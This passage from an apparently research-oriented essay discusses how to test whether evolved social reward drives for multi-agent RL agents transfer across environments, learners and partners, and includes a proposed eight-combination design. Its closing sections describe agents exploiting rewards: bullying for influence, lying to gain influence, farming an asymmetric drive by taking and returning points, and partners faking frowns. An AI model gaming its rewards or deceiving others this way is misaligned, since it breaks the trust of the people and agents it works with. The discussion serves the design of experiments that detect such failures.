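| A non-social drive that pays equally often | Any frequent reward would have helped |
| The same drive with signals from another group | The benefit has nothing to do with the agent's own companions |
| The drive's output as an input, but not as a reward | The drive helps only by giving information |
| Objects that cause the same events as partners | The drive pays for the events even if nobody benefits |
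| A new search in the target world | No drive of this kind could have helped there |
| Fresh random seeds after selection | The drive won the search by luck |

A curiosity reward is a fair non-social control only if it rewards agents as often as the social drive does. The experimenter could record how often the social drive rewards untrained agents in the target world, and by how much, then adjust the curiosity reward to match. The match holds only at the start because the two groups of agents will soon behave differently, so the experimenter should report both reward rates throughout training.

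A drive can be tested with signals from another group. In the reward networks of Wang and colleagues, the player's own recent reward stays real, but the other four inputs come from players in a separate episode. The intrinsic reward then varies about as much as before, but the player can't influence the part that depends on others. If the drive still helps, its benefit did not come from what the player does for its companions. The borrowed signals should start from a random point in the other episode, because selfish groups in Harvest all run out of apples at about the same stage, and another group's rewards would otherwise still indicate how the player's own group is doing. If the agents do worse than with extrinsic reward alone, the reason may be the noise in the borrowed signals.

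A drive's output may help agents as information as well as reward. Wang and colleagues' players also received their latest intrinsic reward as an input, so swapping the signals changes both their input and their reward. Jaques and colleagues separated the two effects by training some agents that could see the others' actions but got no reward for influence. These agents did better than ordinary ones, though eventually not as well as agents that also received the reward. The equivalent test for an evolved drive is to show new agents the drive's output without adding it to their reward.

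Suppose a machine replaces the companion beside the river and removes the two apples that the companion used to eat. Nobody gains, and the cleaner loses 0.6 points with every cleaning. If drive A counts apples that disappear, it still gives its agent a reward of 1 per cleaning, so the agent keeps cleaning and loses 60 points over 100 chances. Drive C rewards its agent when the companion receives a reward. The machine receives none, so the agent stops cleaning. If the machine also sent out a false reward signal, drive C's agent would keep cleaning too. That would show only that the drive relies on the signal, not that it is fitted to a world where the signal is accurate.

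A failed transplant is hard to interpret without a new search in the target world, though this is the most demanding control. If a thorough search there finds no drive that helps, we learn little from the transplant's failure. If it finds one, the experimenter can test that drive in the original home world. A drive that works in both worlds shows that a more general drive was available and the original search missed it. If each drive works only where it evolved, the two worlds may need different preferences, or each drive may be fitted to its own world. Testing each drive at home with another group's signals would help here, because a drive that really depends on companions should then lose its benefit.

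### Luck and tuning

The best candidate in a noisy search usually looks better than it is. If 120 candidates were all equally good, and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.05, the top score would on average be about 0.13 too high. An experimenter who reused that score as the drive's performance in its original environment would see a drop after moving the drive to any other environment, even an identical one. The scores of Metoyer's evolved finalists all dropped in this way when new agents trained on them. To avoid this error, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* used separate sets of random seeds for the search, for choosing the winner and for the final test.

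Players in the same run affect one another, so their results are not independent. Ten runs with five players each therefore provide ten independent observations of the drive, not fifty. Even a hundred runs with one drive provide little evidence about the search method, because repeating the search might produce a different drive.

Metoyer counted a difference as a meaningful improvement only if it was at least 0.05 and passed a statistical test that allowed for the number of comparisons. The evolved drive did not beat the random-search drive by this standard on either home task, but Metoyer points out that this does not show that they are equal. Similarly, if a transplanted drive doesn't significantly beat the baseline, it may have failed, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an improvement.

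### A proposed design

No study has used the design proposed below. It changes the environment, the learner and the partners, separately and together. The drive could be one of the shared reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved in Cleanup, using the group's total extrinsic reward as fitness.

| What changes | Home setting | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Cleanup | A new map where players grow apples by opening water gates instead of cleaning |
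| Learner | Actor-critic agents | Q-learning agents with neural networks |
| Partners | All five players have the drive | Three players have it, and two learn from extrinsic reward alone |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In each, the experimenter would train new groups in five ways: with extrinsic reward alone, with the frozen drive, with the group's total as a reference reward, with a non-social drive that gives reward equally often, and with the frozen drive and another group's signals. In the mixed groups, only the three players that would have the drive receive these rewards, and the other two keep their extrinsic reward. With 20 runs per method in each combination, the design takes 8 × 5 × 20 = 800 runs, plus any new searches.

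The combination with nothing changed is also necessary. If the drive doesn't help beginners in Cleanup itself, its failure elsewhere says nothing about transfer.

The combined changes matter because a drive can work under each change alone and fail under them together. Drive A, for example, gives the cleaner a reward of 1 per cleaning when the companion eats the apples, but the cleaner loses 0.6 immediately. The table shows what that reward is worth to the cleaner at the moment of cleaning.

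| Learner's discount factor | Companion eats after 5 steps | Companion eats after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The reward stays above 0.6 with either a longer delay or a less patient learner, but with both, the agent stops cleaning. An experimenter who made only one change at a time would have called this drive general across delays and across learners, and would not have expected it to fail when the changes were combined.

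The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as a pass or a failure. For example, the drive could pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for its transfer score lies above 0.5, and fail if the whole interval lies below 0.2, though these thresholds are arbitrary. Any other result would be inconclusive. If the gap between the baseline and the reference is too small for a score, the experimenter should use the raw difference in fitness instead. Wherever the drive fails, the experimenter runs a new search with as many candidates as the original.

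| Outcome | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The drive passes everywhere, and both controls do much worse | It is general relative to these changes |
| The drive passes, but so does the non-social drive | More frequent reward or exploration may explain the benefit |
| The drive passes, but works equally well with another group's signals | The benefit does not depend on the agent's own companions |
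| It fails only in the new environment, where a new search succeeds | It is fitted to Cleanup, or the new game needs a different preference |
| It fails, and a new search in the same setting fails too | No verdict, since the setting may leave no room for such a drive |
| It fails only with the new learner | It made up for a weakness of the old learner, or the new one can't use it |
| It fails only with selfish partners | It relied on partners that had the same drive |
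| It passes each single change but fails when changes combine | It is general only within a narrow range |

A pass or a failure does not prove whether the drive is general. With selfish partners, whether the drive passes also depends on whose points are counted. Harvest would be a good additional target, but it belongs outside the main design because it changes the social problem itself, so a failure there would be harder to interpret.

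### A general drive need not be benevolent

A drive can be general without helping anyone. Reversing the signs in drive C produces a spiteful drive, which rewards an agent for its companion's losses. It depends on the same relation to the companion as drive C and holds in exactly the same worlds. A search that scored agents by how far they finished ahead of their companions could well select this spiteful drive, which could then transfer perfectly to other contests.

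The reward that Jaques and colleagues designed is a more realistic example, though a search did not find it. An agent k receives its extrinsic reward plus a weighted influence reward, which for each other agent j is:

influence of k on j = KL[ p(j's action | k's action) ‖ p(j's action) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first distribution describes what j is likely to do given what k did. The second averages over everything k might have done. Suppose j goes left with probability 0.9 if k steps forward and 0.1 if k stays still, and k does each half the time. On average, j goes left with probability 0.5. If k steps forward, k's reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. k gets the same reward whether j finds an apple on the left or walks into a trap.

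Influence often turned out to be helpful in their experiments. In one small world, an agent could open a box in which another agent was trapped, or ignore it and eat apples. After training, agents with only extrinsic reward never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, since a free agent reacts to far more than a trapped one. In Cleanup, one influential agent moved only to get apples, so the others could tell from its movements that there were apples they couldn't see.

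Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward in both games. The figures are the group's points per episode.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

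All three versions beat the extrinsic reward in both games, although none beat inequity aversion in both. Jaques and colleagues tuned the weight of the influence reward for each game and increased it gradually during training. In the version that works through actions, one of the five agents received the reward in Cleanup and three in Harvest. The experiment therefore did not move an unchanged drive from one game to the other, but the results still make it plausible that a drive to influence others could transfer as well as a drive to help them.

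Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in a non-cooperative way. Harvest makes this possible because players can use a beam to fine one another 50 points. If the others scatter whenever one player aims its beam at them, that player has a great deal of influence. Having fewer players near the apples might even raise the group's total score, so a bully could pass a test based only on that total.

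Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer because the listeners learn from their own extrinsic reward and can ignore messages that don't help them. The agents that messages influenced most tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, and they note that a liar would lose its influence over time in that setting. If agents met only once, a lie might work, and the drive would still reward the liar for its influence.

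Other drives that concern agents can turn from helpful to hostile with a small change. An agent's *empowerment* is the amount of control its actions give it over its own future. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents behave egoistically or altruistically depending on whose empowerment they maximize. Jaques and colleagues describe a video game opponent, built by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, that increases its own empowerment and reduces the player's. A drive to reduce other agents' options might work in any game where having options helps.

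A drive that favours the group can still leave some members badly off. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value one another's rewards in Cleanup, every group that earned more than 20 points in total had at least one member that earned zero or less. To find out whether a drive is benevolent, an experimenter has to measure what happens to each of the other agents, preferably in a world where helping them and influencing them require different actions. One such world has contaminated soil beside the river, so every apple the cleaner grows changes what its companion does and also harms the companion.

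A pass also doesn't show that a drive can resist exploits missing from the test, such as Metoyer's reset button. Metoyer writes, "A selection environment can only select against failures it contains." Similarly, a transfer test can reveal only the failures that are possible in its target world.

A social drive could have a similar weakness. Suppose it gives the agent a reward of 0.5 for each point a companion gains but subtracts nothing for a loss. As long as the agent can't harm its companion, this drive is identical to drive C. But if the agent can take a point away and then give it back, it gets 0.5 each time without leaving its companion better off. Partners could also exploit a drive, and Wang and colleagues mention deception as a topic for later study. If a drive relied on smiles and frowns instead of exact rewards, a partner could learn to frown whenever it wanted more apples, and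 a test with honest partners would not reveal the problem.
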